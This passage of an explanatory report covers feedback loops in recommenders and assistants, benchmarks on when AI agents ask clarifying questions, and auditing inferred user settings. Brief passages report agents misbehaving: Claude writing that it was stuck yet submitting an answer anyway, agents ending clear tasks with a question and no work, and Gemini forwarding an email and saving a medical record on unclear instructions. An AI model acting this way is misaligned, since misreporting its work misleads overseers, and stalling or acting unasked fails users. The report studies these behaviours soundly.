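Ten silent sessions in a row might seem unlucky, but the assistant also grows more confident when users complain at their normal rate. A complaint multiplies the odds by $0.1/0.3$. In log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, the average change per session is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3}\approx 0.12.$$

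A complaint lowers the log-odds by much more than a silent session raises them, but silent sessions are nine times as common.

| Sessions | Complaints | How sure the assistant is | Users like this who really want short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 1 | 83% | 60% |
| 20 | 2 | 94% | 60% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.8% | 60% |

The assistant has learned nothing, because its users' silence doesn't depend on what they want. A developer who checks the records may even find them reassuring, because they show silence in 90% of sessions, the same rate the assistant's model would predict if every user wanted short answers.

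An assistant that used the true rate of complaints would stay at 60%. It would avoid overconfidence but still wouldn't learn what the user wants, partly because it can't observe how the same person responds to a long answer while it gives only short ones.

Restrictions can also create feedback loops. If ChatGPT mistakes an adult taking evening classes for a teenager and steers her into guided study, her conversations may come to look more like schoolwork, which could seem to confirm that she is a teenager. This is only a possibility, but testing the classifier on adults with unrestricted accounts would not reveal it.

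### When the guess changes the person

In the example of short answers, the user's wishes stay the same while the assistant's estimate drifts. With recommender systems, the person's tastes may also drift towards the recommendations.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied this mathematically. Let $\mu_t$ be a person's interest in some kind of item at time $t$, positive if they like it and negative if they don't. In a simple version of the model, each showing of the item changes their interest to

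$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b.$$

Suppose $b$ is zero and the interest starts at 1. If $k$ is 0.05, the interest grows to about 11.5 after 50 showings. If $k$ is −0.05, because the person tires of the subject, the interest shrinks to about 0.08. The same recommendations can therefore greatly strengthen an interest or nearly eliminate it, depending on how the person reacts.

Jiang and colleagues also proved theorems about people whose reactions are partly random. Suppose a system keeps showing an item forever, and a person's interest in it always has some chance of rising when high and some chance of falling when low. Under a mild continuity condition, the interest will then pass any limit at some point, with probability 1. If each change in interest also has a maximum size, and very strong likes and dislikes grow stronger on average by at least a fixed amount, the interest goes to one extreme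 and stays there. The proofs don't establish whether real people meet these conditions.

The researchers then simulated a person who could see five of 100 items at a time. Clicking raised the person's interest in some items and lowered it in others, and ignoring an item had the opposite effect. Recommenders that tried to show what the person liked soon narrowed their recommendations to about five items. One that knew the person's current interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks, and random recommendations did so most slowly.

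Better guesses can speed up this kind of loop rather than protect people from it. They can also hide it, because a person with extreme interests is easy to predict, so a company that measured only how often people clicked would see its recommender improving.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe an even simpler case, which shows how a loop can separate two similar people. A person's interest in political news, $x$, lies between 0 and 1. The platform recommends $r = 1$ (more of it) if $x$ is above 0.5 and $r = 0$ otherwise, and the interest then moves part of the way towards the recommendation:

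$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, r_t.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, someone who starts at 0.52 reaches 0.98 after 30 rounds, while someone who starts at 0.48 falls to 0.02. The platform's guesses about them barely differed at the start, but after a few rounds each looks obviously right.

### Do recommendations narrow what people choose?

Simulations based on real shopping and listening data give more mixed results than these models. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), an early example, supports the worry. It simulated recommenders whose data came from people who had already seen recommendations. Users began to behave more alike without getting more value from what they chose.

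But people's purchases can become more alike even as each person buys a wider variety. If a million shoppers who usually buy only coffee all add the same popular kettle, every basket becomes more varied while total sales become more concentrated. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a simulation based on Amazon purchases. The feedback loop broadened what individuals bought, mainly among medium and heavy buyers, but concentrated demand on a few products.

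Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, later called the individual broadening illusory in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They simulated two years of Amazon shopping and of listening on the music service Last.fm, retraining eight kinds of recommender each month and varying how often people followed recommendations, from never to always. At the end, people who followed recommendations more often usually had more varied consumption, especially in music. But each person's consumption became less varied over time, however often they followed recommendations.

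These two findings are compatible, and the second doesn't show that recommendations caused the decline. Variety fell along similar paths at every rate, including zero, so most of the decline may have come from how the simulated people chose for themselves. When they ignored the recommender, 40% of the items they considered came from their own most frequent past choices, which builds in repetition. Finding the effect of recommendations requires comparing people who follow them with people who don't, and that comparison mostly favoured recommendations.

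The measure of variety also needs careful interpretation, because it shows how evenly people spread their consumption over items they have already tried. Someone who plays ten familiar artists equally often scores higher than someone who mostly plays one of them, even if neither has discovered anything new. The researchers think this explains part of the apparent gain on Last.fm.

Total demand on Amazon became more concentrated. With one recommender, a standard measure of inequality between products rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. The change was much smaller on Last.fm, and concentration levelled off over time on both services.

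How much recommendations narrow over time also depends on the type of recommender. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, had language models play about 24,000 Amazon customers through 15 rounds of recommendation, choice and retraining. They compared two traditional recommenders with two generative ones, which represent each product as a sequence of codes and produce a recommendation code by code. Most of the recommenders ended with a narrower range of product categories, but the generative ones generally narrowed less. One generative recommender stayed about 50% above its starting level on one measure of range throughout.

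Each simulated customer had to buy one of five recommended products in every round. A real shopper could buy nothing or search for something else, and either could be evidence that the recommendations were poor. The simulation left out this evidence, so it may overstate how much a poor recommendation reinforces itself.

Field data are inconclusive. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film site MovieLens in which both recommendations and viewing became narrower over time, but this alone doesn't show what caused the change. In the 2026 review of experiments on real platforms by Barlacchi and colleagues, some experiments found that recommendations widen individual choice and others that they narrow it. There is good evidence that feedback loops can narrow choices, but not that they always do. These studies concern products, music and films. An assistant that learns how long its answers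 should be could easily have a similar loop, but how large that loop would be is an open question.

### Counting the same opinion twice

A loop can also form when a system repeats its summary of someone's views to them and the summary is treated as new evidence. Suppose a user remarks that a short answer was handy. The assistant records that she likes short answers and tells her so a month later. She assumes it has noticed something about her and agrees, and it takes her agreement as confirmation. Both are now more confident, but the only evidence is her original remark.

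In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about such double counting. A group of $n$ people each collect their own noisy evidence about some fact. An AI system combines their opinions and reports the result to everyone, and each person treats the report as independent, although it already includes their own opinion. Let $a$ be the weight that the AI gives each person's opinion relative to its own, and $h$ the weight that each person gives the AI's. Their beliefs converge on the truth if

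$$n\,a\,h \le 1,$$

and almost surely never do if the product is larger. Fresh evidence arrives at a steady rate, whereas above the threshold each round of double counting multiplies what is already there.

With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights exceed 10%. A personal assistant with one user has $n = 1$, so lock-in requires at least one of the two to give the other's opinion more weight than its own. In this model, a user who keeps giving her own experience more weight than the assistant's summary will eventually correct the summary, unless the assistant gives its own opinion so little weight that it amplifies everything she says.

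Qiu and colleagues also had 100 simulated people consult a simulated authority that only summarised their views. On one topic, two opposing camps had nearly merged into one opinion after 200 rounds. In real conversations with ChatGPT models, they found that the variety of concepts in users' messages fell after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, but in other cases it rose. A feedback loop could explain the falls, but so could a new model attracting different users or tasks.

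### What makes errors fade

More data helps only if it would look different when the guess is wrong. In the example of short answers, one honest reply to a question is strong evidence, while fifty more sessions of silence are no evidence at all. When the guess has led to a restriction, a selfie check can provide useful evidence because its result doesn't depend on which version of ChatGPT the person has been using.

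A user's explicit statement can come too late to change a system's behavior if the system weighs it like any other evidence. Suppose a user says that she wants long answers, and the assistant is set to treat such statements as correct 95% of the time. After ten silent sessions, her statement lowers the assistant's confidence that she wants short answers from 95% to 49%. After the 50 sessions in the table, it lowers that confidence only from 99.8% to 96%, so the assistant would keep giving her short answers. An explicit instruction about a setting meant to serve the user should therefore override the estimate.

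Deliberately varying a setting can produce evidence that leaving it fixed would not. An assistant could occasionally give a long answer and see whether the user asks fewer follow-up questions. Counting complaints wouldn't be enough, since this user complains equally often either way. Variation also serves the user worse when the original guess was right. In the model of political news, De Pasquale and colleagues let the platform recommend random content some of the time. If it does so a fifth of the time, people tend to hover around 0.9 or 0.1 instead of approaching 1 or 0. In their simulation, more random content reduced both polarisation and engagement.

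Jiang and colleagues found that adding a little noise to the recommender with exact information about the person's interests made those interests become extreme faster, because the noise helped it find the items that reinforced themselves most strongly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process. A steady supply of new items worked better for some recommenders, since it let them avoid showing any one item indefinitely. But the recommender with exact information still drove interests to extremes, because it kept returning to the same items.

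Expiry limits how far an error can grow. If the assistant reduced the weight of past sessions by 10% after each new one, its confidence in short answers would level off at around 83% on average, instead of approaching certainty. It would still be overconfident, and it would forget real preferences unless users repeated them. In the fallback example, ending the switch after five answers, instead of keeping it for the rest of the conversation, would reduce the share of wrongly affected answers from 10% to about 4%.

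Some restrictions shouldn't be varied at random or allowed to expire. A service can't experiment by giving the adult version to random accounts that may belong to children, and an attacker can wait for a restriction to expire. In these cases, it is usually better to let users appeal with outside evidence, such as proof of a researcher's identity.

People can easily correct what a system has inferred about them only if they can see it. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2021 experiment in which 102 Americans read political news. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half also saw the interests and political leanings the system attributed to them on 11 topics, and could change them with sliders. The system ranked articles by a weighted average of two scores, one learned from votes and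 one based on the sliders, so a user's correction directly affected the ranking however many votes pointed the other way.

The sliders made people more aware of how little variety they were getting, but didn't always make their news more moderate. Among people who began with extreme articles, those with sliders were more likely to move to milder ones, but among people who began with milder articles, those with sliders were somewhat more likely to move towards the extremes. Political variety fell in both groups. This may count as successful correction if the aim is to give people what they ask for, since some evidently wanted more partisan news, but giving people control didn't by itself make their news more varied.

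Researchers rarely test remedies for long enough to show which ones last. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, found only 24 studies that had tested a remedy on live users or through repeated retraining. They also cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies used fixed data and never updated the model, so a feedback loop could not appear. In simulations with many rounds of retraining, some remedies worked at first but later stopped working.

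## How well current AI agents ask

If an AI system guesses wrong about what a user wants, one honest reply can correct the guess, while fifty sessions in which the user doesn't mention it may only reinforce it. It therefore matters whether AI systems can tell when to ask. Most of the recent evidence concerns agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as repairing a program or booking a trip. The timing of a question matters more for agents than in an ordinary chat, because an agent that misunderstands a request may do an hour's work before anyone notices.

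### When an answer still helps

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as a task goes on. They used 84 task variants that each lacked some information, and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps an agent needs when it has full instructions. In other runs, the agent had the information from the start or never received it. The experiment took more than 6,000 runs with four models.

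In one task, the user wants data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet and has CSV files in mind, but the models default to JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. If they learn about CSV 10% of the way through the task, they use it from the beginning. At 50%, two of the three models have to discard several steps, and by 90% all three have finished the job in the wrong format.

Gulati and colleagues describe this loss with a bound. Let $\text{VOI}_d(t)$ be the value of learning a missing fact of type $d$ at time $t$, and let $C_d(t)$ be the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on that fact. Then

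$$\text{VOI}_d(t) \le \text{VOI}_d(0)\,\bigl(1 - C_d(t)\bigr).$$

Suppose knowing the goal from the start raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points. If the agent has already taken three quarters of its actions based on a guess about the goal, the user's answer can add at most 10 points. It may add less, because reconciling old work with new instructions can introduce mistakes. This limit assumes the agent can't undo its earlier actions, which is true of a sent email but not of most edits to a program.

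The table shows results from two of the three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas consists of short jobs with online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software. Each score is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Told from the start | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
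| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Constraint, MCP-Atlas | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did nearly as well as agents that knew it from the start. The score dropped to 0.50 when they learned it at 30%, and learning it at 70% or later made no difference.

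Inputs are facts such as which table holds the customer records. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway through a task, partly because agents can find some of these facts on their own. The evidence for this is stronger on SWE-Bench Pro than on MCP-Atlas, where the gain over never being told had already shrunk from 0.13 to 0.03 by 30% of the way through.

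Constraints are rules about the result, such as which dates to include. Knowing them from the start didn't help agents at all on MCP-Atlas, so those tasks can't be used to measure when an answer about constraints is useful. It helped a good deal on SWE-Bench Pro, and the benefit declined slowly as the answer came later.

Gulati and colleagues' tables don't support the claim in their abstract that any type of answer does worse than none if it comes after the midpoint of a task. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents scored 0.68 when they learned a constraint 90% of the way through and 0.56 when they never learned it. Late answers about goals and inputs also helped. The clearest harm came from late answers about inputs on MCP-Atlas, where agents scored 0.25, compared with 0.33 without an answer, a difference of about two of the 28 pairs of task and model. However, some of the software repairs in SWE-Bench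 Pro took only one step, so their "late" answers came at the very beginning. This makes late answers on that benchmark look somewhat better than they are.

### How often agents ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which the models could ask a simulated user for the missing information. The tasks came from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
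|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

Each prompt in these sessions included a warning that the task might lack critical information and an instruction to ask for it, although the sessions are often described as unprompted. Gemini 3 Flash therefore did not act on a direct hint. Gulati and colleagues label GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because every task had something missing.

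If the MCP-Atlas results are a guide, the agents asked their first questions far too late for answers about the goal to be useful. The harm from asking late is harder to see on TheAgentCompany itself, because even fully informed agents failed most of the tasks and an early answer about the goal didn't measurably help.

An agent that rarely asks can cause trouble. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email and saved a medical record based on unclear instructions. But asking about everything stops work that could have gone ahead. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents ended a clear task by asking a question without doing any of the work. The rate ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash's low rate doesn't show that it asks when it should, because an agent that never asked anything would score 0%.

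A fair test has to penalise both mistakes. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave agents 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps in each. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races without saying what counts as quick. Recall is the share of gaps that an agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that address a gap. The benchmark combines them as

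$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The models' results on the database tasks are below.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
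| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The GPT models mostly failed to notice the gaps. Gemini noticed more of them but asked many irrelevant questions. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than about 9%, and Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

The low solve rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an agent had to close every gap to solve a task. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps will ask about all four only 14% of the time ($0.61^4 \approx 0.14$).

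Another result complicates the advice to ask early. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude ask questions but not look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent can notice many gaps only once it starts looking around, so the best time to ask is often after a short inspection and before the first step that would be hard to reverse.

### Newer models

Better models have since replaced all of these. Gulati and colleagues expect their timing results to apply to newer models, because different models tended to succeed on the same tasks at the same injection points. This is weak evidence, because the same tasks may have been hard for every model.

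*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 74 web tasks. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who phrased each request in their own words and often left out details. GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23% of the tasks that involved finding information and in 53.5% of those that involved an action, such as sending a job offer. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in 11.8% and 49.3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 0% and 6.4%. The tasks differ too much from the earlier ones to show a trend, but models from the same three companies still differ widely in how often they ask.

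Only 24% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with the task's requirements. Some of the 53% may still have been useful, since it is sensible to check before sending a job offer even if the user has already described the offer. On action tasks, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation, and in only 16% of cases where the user told them to go ahead.

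Li and colleagues then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on the users' requests showed no clear change, going from 0.434 to 0.421. On action tasks whose instructions were already complete, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user answered with conditions that were not in the task. In a similar case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, but the site had data only for 2024, and all four tasks failed. The original request, which prompted no question, succeeded.

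Asking more questions wouldn't have solved most of the problems. When a user's own wording led to a lower score than the original instructions, the agent had usually addressed what the user said but still got something wrong. Requirements the user never mentioned were the sole cause in only 17% of these cases.

Some gaps give an agent no sign that anything is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the goal, the context or the constraints from 48 tasks and tested versions of GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 on them in 20,160 runs. Without a clear goal, agents often got stuck. When the request left out the constraints, such as which files were off limits, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but they broke a rule every time, so their success rate was 0%.

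Because nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Agents with full instructions succeeded about 76% of the time, so agents must have asked questions in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints.

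When an agent breaks a rule it never received, the user gets the wrong result, even though the agent is hardly to blame. Settings have the same problem. For example, nothing stops an assistant from storing a medical detail in its memory when the user would have objected, so nothing prompts it to ask.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks. Huang and colleagues ran each model in four harnesses, programs that supply the model's context and operate its tools. Agents asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an assistant asks without training a new model.

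### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it gained up to 1 more point for the share of gaps it had found. Recall, precision and the number of solved tasks improved. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps.

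The point values amount to a decision about how much a question costs. If a question has a chance $p$ of addressing a gap, its immediate reward is positive when

$$0.3p - 0.1(1-p) > 0,$$

which means $p > 25\%$. The final reward pushes the threshold lower still. A model trained this way will ask questions that are more likely than not to be useless, which may suit a programmer starting a long job but would annoy someone who wants a recipe.

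Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for what its answer reveals about the user's goal. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $Q$ the question, $A$ the answer and $G^*$ a description of the real goal that is $L$ tokens (pieces of words) long. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Bigl[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Bigr].$$

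The reward is positive if the answer raises the probability the model assigns to the real goal. Staying silent gives a reward of zero, so training doesn't encourage questions whose answers would only confuse the model. A very small model trained this way asked questions on behalf of five larger agents that handled customer service for shops and airlines. The agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. An untrained model several times the small model's size asked twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate.

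Like other rules based on uncertainty, this reward can favour questions whose answers wouldn't change what the agent does. The gain was also modest because missing information wasn't the main problem for one of the agents. In a test, even a full description of what the user wanted raised that agent's success only from 15.4% to 18%.

*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to ask the user questions before a research agent starts a report that may take half an hour to write. The training rewards questions that resemble items on a hidden list of the user's wishes, and penalises repetition, irrelevance and asking several questions at once. About 36% of the model's questions matched a wish on the list, compared with 21% for the best rival. On one benchmark, reports from OpenAI's research agent scored 36.6 overall without questions, 40.3 with OpenAI's own questions and 44.9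 with IntentRL's.

The reports were best after nine questions and worse after twelve. At a precision of 36%, about six of those nine questions match nothing on the user's list. The simulated user could flag a question as repetitive or irrelevant, but each conversation still ran for its set number of turns, whereas a real person might have given up.

### What questions cost real people

All three training methods, and the tests by Gulati, Trinh, Li and their colleagues, rely on simulated users or scripted answers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers in 165 service tasks, such as booking a flight to Seattle, and gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to real people, the best simulator scored 76, while groups of people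 compared with one another scored about 93.

The simulated users were too cooperative, gave most of their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large difference between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.

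Simulated users can lead an experiment to overstate or understate the value of questions. Asking looks better than it is if they always give clear answers, but it can look worse if they make up conditions, as Li and colleagues' users did.

Real people may not answer an AI's questions. In one study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only one of ten participants directly answered the clarifying questions asked by an AI that gave health information. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider". In an earlier study with different versions of the AI, all or nearly all participants had answered. Participants tended to skim longer replies, so a question probably works better on its own than at the end of several paragraphs.

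An answer may also leave out what the agent needs. In the planning experiment by Tang, Fan and colleagues, 43% of people's replies to a wrong plan left it out. On MCP-Atlas, an early answer to a question about goals raised success by 38 points. If 43% of such answers neither helped nor hurt, the average gain would be about 22 points.

Users can't answer some questions. Someone who wants a report on an unfamiliar subject may not know what perspectives there are to choose from, but can probably say how soon they need it.

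Interruptions burden people even when the question is easy to answer. Gulati and colleagues cite two experiments, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) and Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008). The first found that the effect of an interruption on a person's work depends on when it comes, and the second measured the burden of recovering from one. When an agent works in the background, its questions can also delay the job. If one appears just after the user has left for a two-hour meeting, the whole job waits for two hours. None of the three training methods included a measure of tiredness or irritation, so the numbers of questions that came out best are probably too high for real users.

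### When to ask, act or wait

In these experiments, users wanted the agent to succeed and had no reason to lie, so the findings offer little guidance on age limits or restrictions on misuse. Horvitz's comparison of benefits and drawbacks still applies to settings meant to serve the user, and the newer results help estimate some of the values it requires.

An agent should ask first when the answer affects most of the work, it can't find the answer itself, and a mistake would have serious consequences. If someone requests a quarterly report, the agent can check whether earlier reports used fiscal or calendar quarters. If the files don't show which to use, asking before it builds the first table could keep it from having to redo the whole report. Because agents rarely detect missing constraints, developers shouldn't rely on the agent's own uncertainty to trigger questions about them. They can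 instead require confirmation before actions such as deleting files, contacting other people or saving health information to memory.

Showing the user a draft works better than asking first when the draft is quick to make and easy to judge. A user who can't describe the tone she wants for an email will often recognise it when she reads it, so the agent should write the email and leave it unsent. The same applies to the length of an answer or the layout of a chart, where a wrong first attempt takes a few seconds and the agent learns more from the user's reaction than it would from asking an abstract question.

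For settings that users can't easily judge in advance, a reversible default is usually the better choice. For example, many ChatGPT users seemed to prefer normal-speed answers to waiting, so an assistant could answer at normal speed and include a button for requesting a more careful answer. The default has to be visible, and undoing it has to restore the earlier state, which is only partly possible when a stored preference has already shaped ten answers.

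Often the assistant should leave its uncertainty about a user unresolved. If someone asks how many grams are in six ounces, it doesn't need to find out whether she is a vegetarian, even if it is very unsure and might one day suggest a recipe. Near the end of a short task, a question may come too late to be useful. If an agent has nearly finished when it realises that it guessed which customer table to use, it can complete the work and say which one it chose. In software repair, where late answers still helped, it should probably stop and ask.

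## How to audit an inferred configuration

When a system acts on a guess without asking the user, someone has to check the result afterwards. An audit should establish what the system inferred, what evidence it used, what it changed, whether the inference was right, and whether the change helped.

Suppose an assistant decided in March that a user prefers short answers. A good log can show that it relied on a single remark and has kept her answers under 150 words ever since, but not whether she prefers them that way. Asking the assistant won't settle that, because models' reports of their own over-inference are unreliable. A wrong guess does no harm if it never affects an answer, and even a correct one may have done harm, for example if a short answer about her medication left out a warning.

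### What to record about each decision

The log needs an entry for every change, with enough detail for someone else to reconstruct it. The entries in this example are invented.

| What to record | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Signals used | A link to her message of 3 March: "That short answer was handy" | Whether the evidence supports the guess |
| Guess and probability | Prefers short answers, 82% | Calibration |
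| Threshold and classifier version | 80%, version 14 | Whether the system followed its own rule |
| Setting before and after | No limit, then 150 words | What changed |
| Duration | From 3 March until she changes it | How many answers the change affected |
| Notice | None | Whether she had a chance to object |
| Correction | She asked for more detail on 9 April, but the limit stayed | Whether the system responds to corrections |

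The classifier version matters because an upgrade can change what a score of 82% means. If several guesses shaped one answer, their entries should share a reference number so an auditor can trace a bad answer to all of them.

The operator also needs entries for at least a random sample of the cases in which the system changed nothing. Without them, an auditor can count wrong flags but can't find the cases the classifier missed.

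Such a log is sensitive, since it may contain a guess that someone is 15 or intends harm. If the log links to the original message instead of copying it, the evidence disappears when the user deletes the message. The operator should then delete the guess too, because nobody can check it anymore.

### How many cases to review

To find out how often flags are wrong, the operator can draw a random sample of flagged cases and establish the truth about each one. If a share $p$ of the flags is wrong, a sample of $n$ cases estimates that share to within about

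$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

with 95% confidence. The margin is widest when half the flags are wrong. For 400 cases it is then 4.9 percentage points, however many users the service has. If 272 of the 400 flags turn out to be wrong, the true share is probably between 63% and 73%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Misses are rarer, so finding them takes a larger sample. If 0.1% of unflagged cases were misses, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged cases would contain no misses only about 5% of the time ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$). An operator that finds no misses in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate among unflagged cases is below 0.1%.

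Whether that is reassuring depends on the base rate. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, the classifier missed 5,000 minors among 907,500 unflagged accounts, or 0.55%. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 17 of them, enough to reveal the problem. But if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 3,000 would probably contain no misses even if the classifier caught nothing. For rare dangers, the operator has to submit requests it knows are harmful and count how many the classifier catches. Even then, real attackers may think of requests that the testers didn't.

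An auditor should also check calibration separately for different groups. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 people an 80% chance of wanting short answers, and 800 of them do. The classifier is well calibrated overall, but those 800 could consist of 430 out of 500 native speakers and 370 out of 500 people writing in a second language. The true rates are then 86% and 74%, so a system with an 80% threshold for acting is too quick to act on guesses about the second group. Each group needs a large enough sample of its own, since 400 cases drawn from all users may include only a handful from a small group.

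### Asking users, and relying on their complaints

The operator can check a guess about users' preferences by asking a random sample of them. It should ask before revealing the guess, because people may agree with whatever the system tells them about themselves. Asking which of two answers they prefer is usually better than asking whether they like short answers in general.

The margin of error doesn't account for users who don't reply. Suppose the operator asks 1,000 users, 400 reply, and 80 of those say the guess was wrong. That is 20%, with a margin of about 4 points. But the true share could be anywhere from 8%, if every guess about the other 600 was right, to 68%, if every one was wrong. Following up with some of the people who didn't reply may be more useful than asking thousands more.

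Complaints are easier to collect, but they are a biased sample, because a user has to notice a mistake and mind it enough to write. A teenager who gets the adult version by mistake, for example, has no reason to complain. Or suppose a router sends 1,000 easy questions to a slow model and 1,000 hard ones to a weak model. If 5% of users complain about a needless wait and 0.1% about an answer that could have been better, the operator receives 50 complaints about speed and one about quality.

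People also find it hard to recognise when a model could have inferred something about them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts from which a language model could infer one personal detail, such as the writer's income or place of birth. Participants did only slightly better than chance at judging which details a model could infer. The texts were artificial online comments, and people may do better with their own conversations. Still, someone who doesn't realise that an assistant can infer their income is unlikely to report that it did so wrongly, so complaints can help auditors find faults but not estimate how common they are.

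### Replaying a request with a different label

The operator can test how an inferred label affects an answer by running the same request again with only that label changed. Each version needs many runs because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The operator should also compare two batches run with the same label to see how much they differ by chance.

*TalkTuner*, an experimental chat interface, let users do this kind of replay. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes how the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to infer a user's likely age, gender, education and social class from the internal activity of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They could also change that activity so that the model answered as if the user were, say, poor or a man. They tested this on 30 questions for each trait. With the best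 method, another model correctly identified from the answers which label they had set for 93% to 100% of the questions.

Some of the effects were hard to foresee. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the label set to low social class, it said there were no direct flights.

Yan and colleagues removed a demographic signal from a model's internal activity instead of reversing it. This reduced the stereotyped film suggestions at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, but removing one trait's influence sometimes disturbed another's. They also found that two cues together shifted suggestions by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. An auditor who tests cues only one at a time would therefore misjudge their effect on real users, whose messages usually contain several.

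A replay shows how the label affected the answer, but not which answer was better for the user. It also can't show how users would have behaved over the following weeks if the assistant had treated them differently.

### Leaving some cases unconfigured

Measuring those longer-term effects requires an experiment. Whenever the system is about to shorten users' answers, it could leave the answers unchanged for a few randomly chosen users and record what happens to both groups. Since chance alone decides who gets shorter answers, any large difference between the groups is probably due to the change. The unchanged group also provides evidence unaffected by the feedback loop.

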